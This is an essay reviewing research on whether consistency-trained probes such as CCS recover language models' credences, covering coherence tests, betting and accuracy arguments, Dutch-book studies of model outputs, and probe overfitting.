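Contrast-consistent ranking appears to come closest to testing these proposals in training. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) developed it from CCS in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* to put items in order rather than divide them into true and false. To rank countries by size, for example, they gave the model a sentence about each country's size with a blank for the answer, recorded the activation at the blank, and trained a linear probe to turn it into a score. They trained the probe without correct rankings, using losses that favored scores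 that separated the items clearly and consistently.

Comparing items in pairs can produce a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. To prevent this, Stoehr and colleagues designed a loss that applies to the whole list. With four items, all four must have at least the lowest rank, three at least the next, two at least the one after that, and only one the top rank. Its consistency term pushes the probe's outputs towards these counts, and a confidence term pushes each output towards 0 or 1.

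They tested the probes on six datasets, with tasks that included ordering countries, grading adjectives from "small" to "microscopic", and ranking people by wealth from a short text. On two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than prompting did. On the larger MPT-7B, they did at least as well as prompting. However, the loss that considers the whole list ranked items less accurately on average than one that compares three items at a time, even though it guarantees consistency more strongly.

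Transitivity rules out most patterns of answers. Eight items allow 28 comparisons, which a probe could label in about 268 million ways, but only 40,320 of these correspond to an ordering. However, ordering countries by area, by population or alphabetically satisfies the constraint equally well, and so does reversing any of these orderings.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that its consistency loss may not matter very much. If so, adding more consistency terms may change the probe less than one would expect from the mathematics.

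### Do truth probes carry over to compound sentences?

Most other experiments train a probe on labels and then test whether its readings are logically consistent. They cannot show that coherence finds beliefs without labels, but they show whether the activations contain anything that satisfies the constraints beyond negation.

Herrmann and Levinstein report that early supervised probes of the kind Azaria and Mitchell trained fell from over 80% accuracy on common facts to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. Accuracy fell even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

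Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the language models are more at fault than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negations of those statements. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, and counted anything above 0.5, the value for guessing, as a success.

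| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without chat or instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the atomic statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. All four kinds of probe did better than chance on both, and for three topics they did noticeably better on conjunctions. To check that the probes were not creating the pattern themselves, Bao and colleagues gave the same model random weights. On statements about animals, the probes then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 when the model had its trained weights.

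This is good evidence that larger models represent something related to truth that extends across connectives, and that a failure on a small model need not discredit the method. But the threshold for success was low, and the measure depends only on how a probe ranks statements. A probe could rank every true conjunction above every false one and still assign 0.9 to "A and B" and 0.8 to A. Bao and colleagues therefore show that probes can generalize across logical forms, but not that their readings are coherent.

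### Premises and context

Another constraint is on how a credence should change after the model reads new text. Reading that four children are playing in water should raise the credence that the children are wet, or at least not lower it, and reading something unrelated should not change it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe outputs follow these rules on four language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used supervised probes as well as CCS and a variant of it, neither of which needs labels.

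They measured how much a relevant premise changed the reading for a claim, then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence. The table gives the size of each replacement's effect as a multiple of the relevant premise's effect, so the ideal value is zero. The results are for Llama-2-7b on school science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate.

| Source of the reading | Accuracy | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
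|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output probabilities | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Supervised probe (logistic regression), training data without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| The same, training data with premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Label-free variant of CCS, training data without premises | 63% | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| The same, training data with premises | 87% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The supervised probe was right 93% of the time, but a string of random characters moved its readings about as much as a relevant premise did. Training on examples with premises roughly halved this error. Errors were not consistently lower for the larger model, Llama-2-13b.

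Negated premises raise a harder problem. Suppose the text says that "New York is in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect. If the model accepts the text, its credence in claims that rest on New York's location should fall or return to what it was without the premise. If it relies on its existing belief about where New York is, the denial should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues score how far a probe departs from each of these patterns and point out that no probe can get zero on both. We can't tell which pattern is coherent without knowing whether the model accepts the text, which is itself a question about its beliefs. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned more towards accepting the text.

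Schouten and colleagues also moved Llama-2-13b's activations for affirmed premises towards "false" along a probe's direction. The readings for claims that followed from those premises fell by at most about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences, which a test of coherence alone could not have shown.

### Measuring the coherence of decoded probabilities

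We can test coherence in the numbers a model writes out, in the probabilities it gives to next words, and in the numbers a probe decodes from its activations. Coherence in one does not guarantee coherence in another. A model could write 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation by subtracting, whatever its activations contain. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tests next-word probabilities, so its results concern a model's output and don't establish what a probe would find.

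Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured decoded probabilities directly in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. Their probes gave each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. Another probe did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P".

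In the logic they use, such a conditional is neither true nor false when x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. Four inequalities follow, one of which is that the conditional cannot be more likely to be true than P is. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four exactly in any combination of model and subject.

That sounds worse than it is, because confident readings leave little room for error. Suppose the probe gives both x and P a 0.99 probability of being true, with 0.005 each for false and neither. The probability that the conditional is true must then lie between 0.985 and 0.99, and a little noise can push the reading outside that range. Dies and colleagues therefore also measured the distance to the nearest coherent readings, much as Hess and Levine propose. The median adjustment per number was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical uses and 0.062 for definitions.

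They describe these adjustments as modest, and they are small, but readings that contain a plain logical mistake may need only a small adjustment. Making 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 coherent, for example, takes an adjustment of only 0.033 per number. A probe could also reach a distance of zero trivially, by giving a probability of one third to each of the three options for every statement and every conditional, which would satisfy all four inequalities.

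The training labels may also account for some of the coherence. Dies and colleagues labelled the conditionals using the same logic that they later used to test the readings, so a probe that predicted those labels well would give roughly coherent readings. They cautiously treat the decoded numbers as estimates of how far a model's representations support a claim, not as direct observations of a unique set of credences.

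Dies and colleagues also report that "x and P" and "P and x" produced different probability estimates, and they had to fix one order for their main analysis of conjunctions. The two sentences are logically equivalent and should receive the same credence, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

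## Whether betting and accuracy arguments apply to activations

The theory of rational belief offers two main arguments that credences should be coherent. Incoherent credences can commit a person to bets that lose money whatever happens, and they are less accurate than some coherent alternative, whatever the facts are. If either argument applied to a network's activations, we would have a reason to expect a model's credences to be coherent, and so to search for them with a consistency probe.

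### The betting argument

George Mallory died on Everest in 1924, and nobody knows whether he had reached the summit. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that he did and 0.5 that he didn't. A unit bet on a claim pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If her credence in a claim is what she considers a fair price for a unit bet on it, she will pay 0.7 for a bet that Mallory reached the summit and 0.5 for a bet that he didn't. The bets cost 1.2 together and exactly one of them pays, so she loses 0.2 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences summed to less than 1, a bookmaker could make a certain profit by buying the bets from her.

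*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem about Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that lose money in every case. For any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the prices of the bets are incoherent. Coherent prices equal the bets' average payoffs under a single probability distribution, so any combination of bets at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution. This would be impossible if the combination lost money in every case.

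The theorem is about prices, so the argument also needs a premise linking prices to credences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the premise is that an agent will find a bet acceptable at odds matching her credence. But she may dislike gambling, and even if she would take either bet alone, she can decline the two together. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this "package principle" objection, that an agent who cares about her total winnings has no obvious reason to accept every bet in the set. Defenders reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency, since she values a pair of bets at 1.2 when it will plainly pay 1. But this assumes that she values the pair at the sum of the two bets' separate values.

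She could also price each bet so that the possible gain, weighted by her credence that the bet will win, equals the possible loss, weighted by her credence that it will lose. If she pays x for the bet that Mallory reached the summit, she gains 1 − x if he did (credence 0.7) and loses x if he didn't (credence 0.5). Setting 0.7(1 − x) = 0.5x gives a price of about 0.583, and the same calculation gives about 0.417 for the opposite bet. The prices sum to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book from these two bets, although her credences still sum to 1.2.

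The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that the argument counts only the losses. If 0.7 and 0.5 are fair prices, she should be as willing to sell the bets as to buy them. If she sells both, she receives 1.2 and pays out 1, for a certain gain of 0.2. Incoherence therefore exposes her to sure gains as well as sure losses, and it isn't obvious why the losses should matter more. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that agents also accept bets they consider better than fair. A coherent agent can then make a sure gain too, for example if someone sells her both bets for 0.8 in total, but only an incoherent agent can suffer a sure loss.

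### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument does without bets. It measures how far credences are from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score adds up the squared differences, so a lower score is better. If Mallory reached the summit, credences of 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. The coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 do better in both cases:

| Credence that he did, that he didn't | Score if he did | Score if he didn't |
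|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

This is called accuracy dominance. Someone who wants accurate credences should not keep 0.7 and 0.5, because she can tell, without knowing what happened on Everest, that another pair is more accurate. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) credit the philosopher James Joyce with proving in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences is accuracy-dominated by a coherent set.

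The improvement of 0.02 is half of the CCS consistency term, which is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0.04. The same holds for any sentence and its negation, so half the consistency term is the amount by which a probe could improve its Brier score whether the sentence is true or false. Consistency training therefore removes some error without labels. But the remaining score, 0.32 or 0.72 here, depends on whether the claim is true, and the training uses no information about that.

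Predd and colleagues proved a more general theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). It assumes a finite number of possible cases and a penalty that adds up over the claims, changes continuously with the forecast and is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects to do worse by reporting anything other than her actual credence. Under these conditions:

- for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible case;
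- for a coherent forecast, no other forecast scores at least as well in every possible case.

The second part means that no incoherent forecast beats a coherent one in every case, so Hájek's objection has no counterpart here. Later work extended the theorem to non-additive penalties, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition that he proved optimal. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that, for a large class of strictly proper rules, the betting and accuracy standards rule out the same credences.

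The assumption of strict propriety matters. Suppose we measured inaccuracy by the absolute difference from the truth instead of the squared difference. Credences of 0.7 that Mallory reached the summit and 0.5 that he didn't would then score 0.8 if he did and 1.2 if he didn't, the same as credences of 0.6 and 0.4. No pair could score lower in both cases, because the two scores always sum to 2. The usual objection to this measure is that it encourages exaggeration. A person with credence 0.7 in a claim would expect to minimize their inaccuracy by moving it to 1.

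### What an activation may lack

An activation can't accept a bet. An investor who traded on a probe's readings of 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation could lose money, which would give him good reason to adjust the readings but would not show that the network had credences. However, a language model running as an agent can trade, and a developer can train it to trade profitably. That training would penalize sure losses, which would give the model something like a stake in the outcome.

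Even so, the penalty would depend only on the trades. The earlier layers of such a model could hold 0.7 and 0.5, and the later layers could divide each number by their sum to give safe prices of 0.583 and 0.417. The model's trades would then be coherent even though the activations that a probe reads were not. This is only a possibility, but it means that sensible betting doesn't establish that the activations are coherent.

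The accuracy argument doesn't depend on betting, but it does assume that truth is the standard for judging the numbers. Hofweber and colleagues point out that truth isn't the standard for every mental state. If I imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant, my imagining isn't faulty just because I'm not one. Likewise, a model's record of a fictional character's beliefs is correct if it matches the character, even if those beliefs are false or incoherent. So before we can fault an activation for being incoherent, we have to know that it expresses the model's own view, and the probe was supposed to determine whether it does.

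Both arguments also assume that the reasoner can work out which cases are possible. For example, 7,387 is 83 × 89, so if we count arithmetic as part of logic, the only coherent credence that it is prime is 0. Someone who hasn't found the factors might sensibly have a credence of 0.3. If we criticize her credence because it is dominated, we are in effect criticizing her for not knowing the answer. A network that uses a fixed amount of computation per token will encounter many cases like this.

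A weaker argument suits limited reasoners better. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint that proposes to define a model's understanding by its resistance to Dutch books, shows that credences can improve without becoming fully coherent. Moving them to the nearest values that satisfy some of the coherence rules, such as those for negation, improves the Brier score in every possible case. On this argument, we might expect a network that aims at accuracy to be coherent about the relations it can easily compute, but not necessarily about others.

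### A norm, a prediction or a condition

At best, these arguments show that credences ought to be coherent. People ought to keep their promises, but we couldn't discover what someone had promised by listing what she did. To identify credences by their coherence, we need either to predict that credences are usually coherent or to count nothing as a credence unless it is coherent.

The prediction that credences are coherent helps identify them only if other features are coherent less often. Suppose 90% of the features expressing a model's credences would pass a coherence test, compared with 30% of its other features. Passing the test would then triple the odds that a feature expresses credences. But it would not help distinguish the model's credences from a consistent character's viewpoint, since features expressing that viewpoint would pass just as often.

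Human credences don't fit the prediction very well. Psychologists find that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities tend to sum to more than 1. Li and colleagues found the same excess in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. They asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, and Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. If a model's internal credences resemble people's judgments in this respect, a search for full coherence could miss them.

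If coherence were a condition of having credences, we could reject incoherent candidates, but a coherent candidate might still not be a credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting odds and called those open to a Dutch book incoherent, so he allowed that a person could have incoherent degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues, who read a model's credence from its yes-or-no answers, explicitly reject the condition for negation. If a model's assent to a negation doesn't match its dissent from the original claim, they conclude that the model is less rational, not that it lacks credences. Some theories of interpretation do make rough coherence a condition of having beliefs, but that claim doesn't follow from the betting or accuracy argument and needs its own defence.

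### Which models ought to be coherent

According to Hofweber and colleagues, whether the norm applies to a language model depends on the model. They call something arational if standards of rationality don't apply to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if the standards apply but it fails to meet them, as with a person who has contradictory beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues consider a model arational if it was trained only to predict ordinary text. Text from the internet contradicts itself, unlike the world people learn from, so requiring coherence would work against the model's task of reproducing how text continues. A developer can give the model's internal states a new standard by fine-tuning it to be truthful, connecting it to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true. Hofweber and colleagues argue that Joyce's accuracy argument then applies to the model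 just as it does to people. They limit this claim to coherence at a single time. They doubt that current models are required to update on evidence by Bayes' theorem, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model.

Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so fine-tuning may not connect a model to the truth as closely as the argument requires. Someone with a purely behavioural view could add that raters reward answers, so it remains open which internal states, if any, acquire the new standard. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the model has belief-like states with a suitable causal connection to its text, but a probe's user can't assume that the direction the probe has found is such a state.

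It is also hard to test whether a model meets the norm. If a fine-tuned model gives contradictory answers, it may be failing to be coherent, or it may be reproducing contradictions in its original training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by training a model from scratch on text whose incoherence the experimenter controls. They report that in related work, a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data were, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms have an effect. But a model that merely predicted its text well would show the same pattern.

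### Whether training for accuracy reaches the activations

One reply is that training favors accurate probabilities whether or not a model has aims. Language models learn to predict text by minimizing log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

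However, training pushes the model towards accuracy about text. Suppose that in the training data, 70% of answers to "Did Mallory reach the summit?" are yes, and 50% of answers to "Did Mallory fail to reach the summit?" are yes. The two questions occur in different documents, so it is logically possible for the answer to be yes in both. A model that gives "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 has an expected log loss of 1.304 over the two questions. With the coherent values 0.6 and 0.4, its loss rises to 1.346. Training would therefore push the model away from coherence here.

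Dragonevskiy shows that such data can arise even if each author is consistent, when writing style is a clue to the author. Disagreement among authors isn't enough. If half of them say Mallory reached the summit and half say he didn't, a model can give both claims a probability of 0.5, which is coherent. But suppose 70% of the authors who write in a formal style believe he reached it, while those who write in a casual style are evenly split. The best text predictor then gives 0.7 to the claim in a formal context and 0.5 to its negation in a casual one. The predictor is right to use style as evidence about the author, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about Mallory. Neither more data nor a larger model would remove this kind of incoherence.

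Asher and Bhar (2024) identify another mismatch between text and claims in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. A language model divides its probability among all possible strings of words, so "Mallory reached the summit" and "Mallory did not reach the summit" together get only part of it, whereas the probabilities of the claims they express must sum to 1. The model also can't give probability 1 to every logically true sentence. Asher and Bhar conclude that models that choose their output by these probabilities will inevitably make logical errors. Their proof is a good reason not to treat the probability of a sentence as a credence, but it doesn't rule out coherent credences elsewhere, such as in the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" or in the activations.

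Training on log loss may still improve a model's internal estimates, because it adjusts every weight that affects the prediction, including those that produce the middle-layer activations. If a model uses an estimate of whether a claim is true to predict what a reliable encyclopedia will say, a better estimate will lower its loss. We can therefore expect the activations to contain some information about truth, which would explain why probes trained with labels do as well as they do.

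But the loss depends on an internal estimate only through the final prediction, so it doesn't fix the scale on which the network stores the estimate. A layer could store credences of 0.6 and 0.4 as their squares, 0.36 and 0.16, and a later layer could take the square roots. The predictions and the loss would be the same as if the layer had stored the credences directly, but the numbers a probe read from that layer would sum to 0.52 instead of 1. Training on log loss also improves some other estimates that a probe could mistake for the model's own credences, such as its estimates of what particular authors believe.

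Fine-tuning on true answers targets the truth of the claims themselves, but it can make a model's answers more accurate and less coherent at the same time. Dragonevskiy found this in one small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, after training it on the correct yes-or-no answers to factual questions. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 86%, averaged over four runs, while its median incoherence about negations rose from 0.237 to 0.331. Incoherence here is the certain loss per unit staked. The Mallory credences score 0.1 on this scale, since the Mallory bets lose 0.2 on a total stake of 2.

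When Dragonevskiy added a penalty for losing to Dutch books, median incoherence fell to 0.003. In two of the four runs, however, the model achieved this with credences that no longer matched the truth. Dragonevskiy describes two forms of this failure. A model can give 0.5 to every claim, or it can give confident answers that are consistent with each other but bear little relation to the facts. Adding a Brier score penalty on claims whose truth was known mostly solved the problem. In ten new runs, accuracy averaged 85% and median incoherence was 0.0015. But this penalty requires labels, and consistency probes are meant to work without them.

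### Dutch books from models' stated probabilities

Several studies from 2026 treat a model's probabilities as betting prices and calculate how much a bookmaker could win. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events these ranges define, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date and collected 365,100 responses, including those to variations in the prompt and the questions.

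In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two middle ranges but 0.8167 to a return in either of them. The first two sum to 0.7833, so a bookmaker can buy bets on the separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range and keep the difference of 0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar divide this by the three units staked, which gives a profit of about 0.011 per unit.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about twice what the Mallory credences would yield. Differences in accuracy were much smaller, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). This somewhat supports the prediction that good forecasters are coherent. But it compares the forecasts of different models, so it can't be used to identify which of the many coherent features inside a single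 model expresses its credences.

The profit depended heavily on the wording of the request. For GPT-OSS-120B, an irrelevant note from the user could increase it by an order of magnitude. One of the worst notes came from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Asking about all 14 events in a single query reduced the profit almost to zero. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

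Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast between separate and joint questions. They tested three models on 30 scenarios built from questions about future events. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules: equivalent descriptions get the same probability, the probabilities of a complete set of outcomes sum to 1, and an event gets at least as much probability as any event that implies it. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These shares don't measure how large the inconsistencies were.

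Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a less interesting one. Within a single conversation, the numbers the model has already written are part of its input, so it can generate the next one to be consistent with them.

Dragonevskiy measured the probabilities of the first word of the answer, so the models could not write out a calculation first. The tests used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and questions in Russian and English. When all the questions had the same format, the median profit was below 0.025 for every model. But when a bookmaker could buy a bet on a claim in one format and sell it in the other, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, also gave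 nearly all its answers with close to full confidence, even on claims about fictional things that it had no way of knowing. A model that always answers 0 or 1 can easily satisfy many of the rules, so Dragonevskiy attributes part of Qwen2.5-7B's apparent coherence to overconfidence.

All these numbers describe outputs. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. For instance, a stray remark in the prompt might change how the model turns an estimate into a number without changing the estimate.

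We could run the same calculation on a probe's readings. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest certain profit per unit staked equals the smallest number d such that changing each price by at most d can make the prices coherent. For 0.7 and 0.5, d is 0.1, because lowering each number by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4. This works for any set of numbers, whether or not anyone would bet on them. Applied to activations, it would be just another measure of distance from coherence, like the one Hess and Levine propose, and it would give the readings none of the betting argument's normative force.

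Whether questions are asked separately or together may still matter for consistency probes. CCS runs the model separately on the two members of each contrast pair, much as Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats. If a model's internal credences also shift between runs, the two credences for a pair may not sum to 1, and CCS would penalize a probe that read both correctly.

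## Whether a probe finds credences or imposes coherence

We train a consistency probe to give coherent outputs, so we should expect them whether or not the model has credences. Suppose a probe gives 0.98 to a sentence and 0.02 to its negation. The activations may already represent one sentence as true and the other as false, and the probe may be reading that difference. Or the activations may contain no such representation, and training may have adjusted the probe's weights until the two outputs summed to one. The loss would be equally low in both cases.

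### The LLaMA 30b experiment

Levinstein and Herrmann ran into this problem in June 2023, when they tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, a 33-billion-parameter model that Meta had released that year. Their experiment is still a clear case of probes that were almost perfectly coherent but no more accurate than chance, though the model is now several generations old.

They built contrast pairs from two of Azaria and Mitchell's sets of statements, one about companies and one about science. Each pair was a plain sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The company set had 550 negated sentences, and about half of each kind of sentence were true. They recorded the activation at the last word of each sentence, in the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of the model's 60 layers. Then they normalized the activations for plain and negated sentences separately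 and divided each group by its standard deviation.

The linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 with accuracies of 53% to 56%. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can respond to combinations of features that a linear probe would miss:

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output for plain sentences | Average output for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
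| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

A CCS accuracy is the higher of the scores from two labellings, so sorting 200 questions by coin flips would score about 53% on average. All these accuracies are therefore close to chance. The last two columns show that the probes in layers 60 and 56 had learned to detect negation. They gave almost 1 to the plain sentences and almost 0 to the negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true. In layer 52 the probes reached a low loss in some other way, which Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify.

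Normalization is meant to prevent a probe from detecting the negation, and it works for linear probes. A linear probe adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations to get the log-odds, which the sigmoid function converts to an output. After normalization, the activations average zero within both the plain and the negated sentences, so the log-odds in each group average to that same constant. They therefore can't be positive for every plain sentence and negative for every negated one.

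A probe with a hidden layer can still tell plain sentences from negated ones after normalization. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and that plain sentences fall at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while negated ones fall at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each number, so normalization changes nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every plain sentence and −1 for every negated one, and a probe with a hidden layer can learn to approximate this product. The short version, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, accordingly says that normalization failed for the probes with a hidden layer, whereas the full paper says this of CCS probes in general. The linear probes must have reached their low loss in some other way.

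The choice of layers may have hurt the results. Burns and colleagues got better accuracy from the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than from the end, and a commenter on the short version reported that the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80. The pairs may also have been harder. Both members usually end in the same word, so the model has to carry the negation forward to that word before a probe can detect its effect. Still, if the set-up was bad, one could not tell from the loss.

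CCS has since done better on other decoder-only models. Schouten and Bloem reached 99% accuracy on Llama-2-7b with statements about cities, and suggest that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have learned a different feature. Farquhar and colleagues got high accuracy with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on film reviews, as long as they used ordinary prompts. So the 2023 failure shows that a probe can reach a low loss without learning anything about truth, but not that CCS fails on decoder-only models.

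### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe with enough weights can fit almost any sorting of its training questions. If each activation contains d numbers, the probe has d weights and a constant to adjust. A training set of n pairs has 2n activations, and each gives one equation, in which the weighted sum plus the constant equals a target. If 2n is at most d + 1 and the activations have no special dependence on one another, the equations can be solved for any targets.

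Normalization makes each group's activations sum to zero, so the probe can't label every question yes or every question no. Any labelling that includes both answers is still possible, however lopsided. With 600 questions and a single yes, for example, the probe can give the "Yes" versions log-odds of 2,995 for that question and −5 for each of the other 599, which sum to zero. It gives the "No" versions the opposite numbers, so every output is within 0.007 of 0 or 1. As a rule of thumb, then, a linear probe can fit any labelling that includes both answers once 2n is at most about d.

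An activation in LLaMA 30b contains 6,656 numbers, and the 550 company pairs give only 1,100 activations. Even if Levinstein and Herrmann had also negated every science statement and trained on everything, there would have been fewer than 6,656 activations. A linear probe could therefore have reached almost zero loss on the training pairs with practically any of the 2⁵⁵⁰ ways of sorting the company questions, so a loss of 0.002 on those pairs is no evidence of what the probe has found. The probes with a hidden layer had over 665,000 parameters.

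Burns and colleagues' experiments were less exposed to this problem. They usually trained on 600 questions in about nine wordings each, which makes about 5,400 pairs and 10,800 activations. The widest activations in their six models, those of GPT-J, contain 4,096 numbers. Past the limit, the freedom to fit anything disappears gradually, and Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier can still fit most labellings until there are about twice as many points as weights. But 10,800 is beyond that too. (The margin is smaller than it looks, because different wordings of the same question probably produce similar activations.)

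They also tested their probes on other datasets, which is better evidence than the number of weights in a probe. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% that CCS averaged when it trained and tested on the same dataset. An arbitrary sorting of product reviews would not carry over to news topics and story endings, so CCS found something already in those models' activations.

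It is less clear how much the coherence training helped to find it. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. Many directions can give almost zero loss on one pair, so the loss can't have singled out the right one. Training probably just moved the probe towards the difference between the pair's two activations. Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no coherence term. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, then sorts the questions by which side they fall on. It averaged 70.1%, about one percentage point less than CCS.

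Burns and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. But Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed, in all their comparisons, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. (Two methods that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of questions.) They conclude that both methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which supports their suspicion that the consistency loss matters little.

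The PCA method also always gives opposite answers for a sentence and its negation, whatever feature it has found. It uses only the difference between the two activations, so swapping the sentence and its negation reverses the sign and therefore the answer. This coherence results from the subtraction, so it is not evidence about the model.

### Why the outputs are not credences

Even if the probe finds a direction along which the model stores its credences, the probe's outputs won't be those credences, because the confidence term favours extreme outputs however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, whereas outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training will therefore push the probe towards the second pair.

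A linear probe can make this move without changing direction. Multiplying its weights and constant by about 11.3 turns an output of 0.6 into 0.99, 0.55 into 0.91, and 0.9 into something indistinguishable from 1, so weak and strong credences end up looking much alike. Larger weights would lower the loss further. How far they grow depends on when the experimenter stops training and on any penalty for large weights, so a reading of 0.99 partly reflects those settings. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS can at best show which answer to a question a model favors.

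A proper scoring rule would discourage the exaggeration. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with credence 0.6 in a claim expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.39 for reporting 0.99, because the penalty for an extreme report is large if the claim turns out false. The CCS loss uses no labels, so it can't penalize extreme reports for being wrong. But a probe trained with labels would learn how likely a claim is to be true given the activations, which may differ from the model's credence.

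Hess and Levine propose several replacements for the confidence term. They weren't trying to cure exaggeration. The original term takes the smaller of two readings, and they needed something that also works for a large set of related claims. Their options are:

- the entropy of the credences, a standard measure of uncertainty (for a large set of claims, the highest entropy of any probability distribution that fits the nearest coherent credences);
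- the same measure with another proper scoring rule in place of log loss;
- a reward for distance from the least decisive credences, which are 0.5 and 0.5 for a single pair;
- no separate term at all, if the incoherence measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The table gives their values for a single pair. Lower values are better for the probe, and s² in the last row is the variance of random noise in the log-odds.

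| Term | Outputs 0.6 and 0.4 | Outputs 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| CCS confidence term | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Minus the squared distance from 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.48 |
| No separate term (expected incoherence from noise) | 0.12 s² | 0.005 s² |

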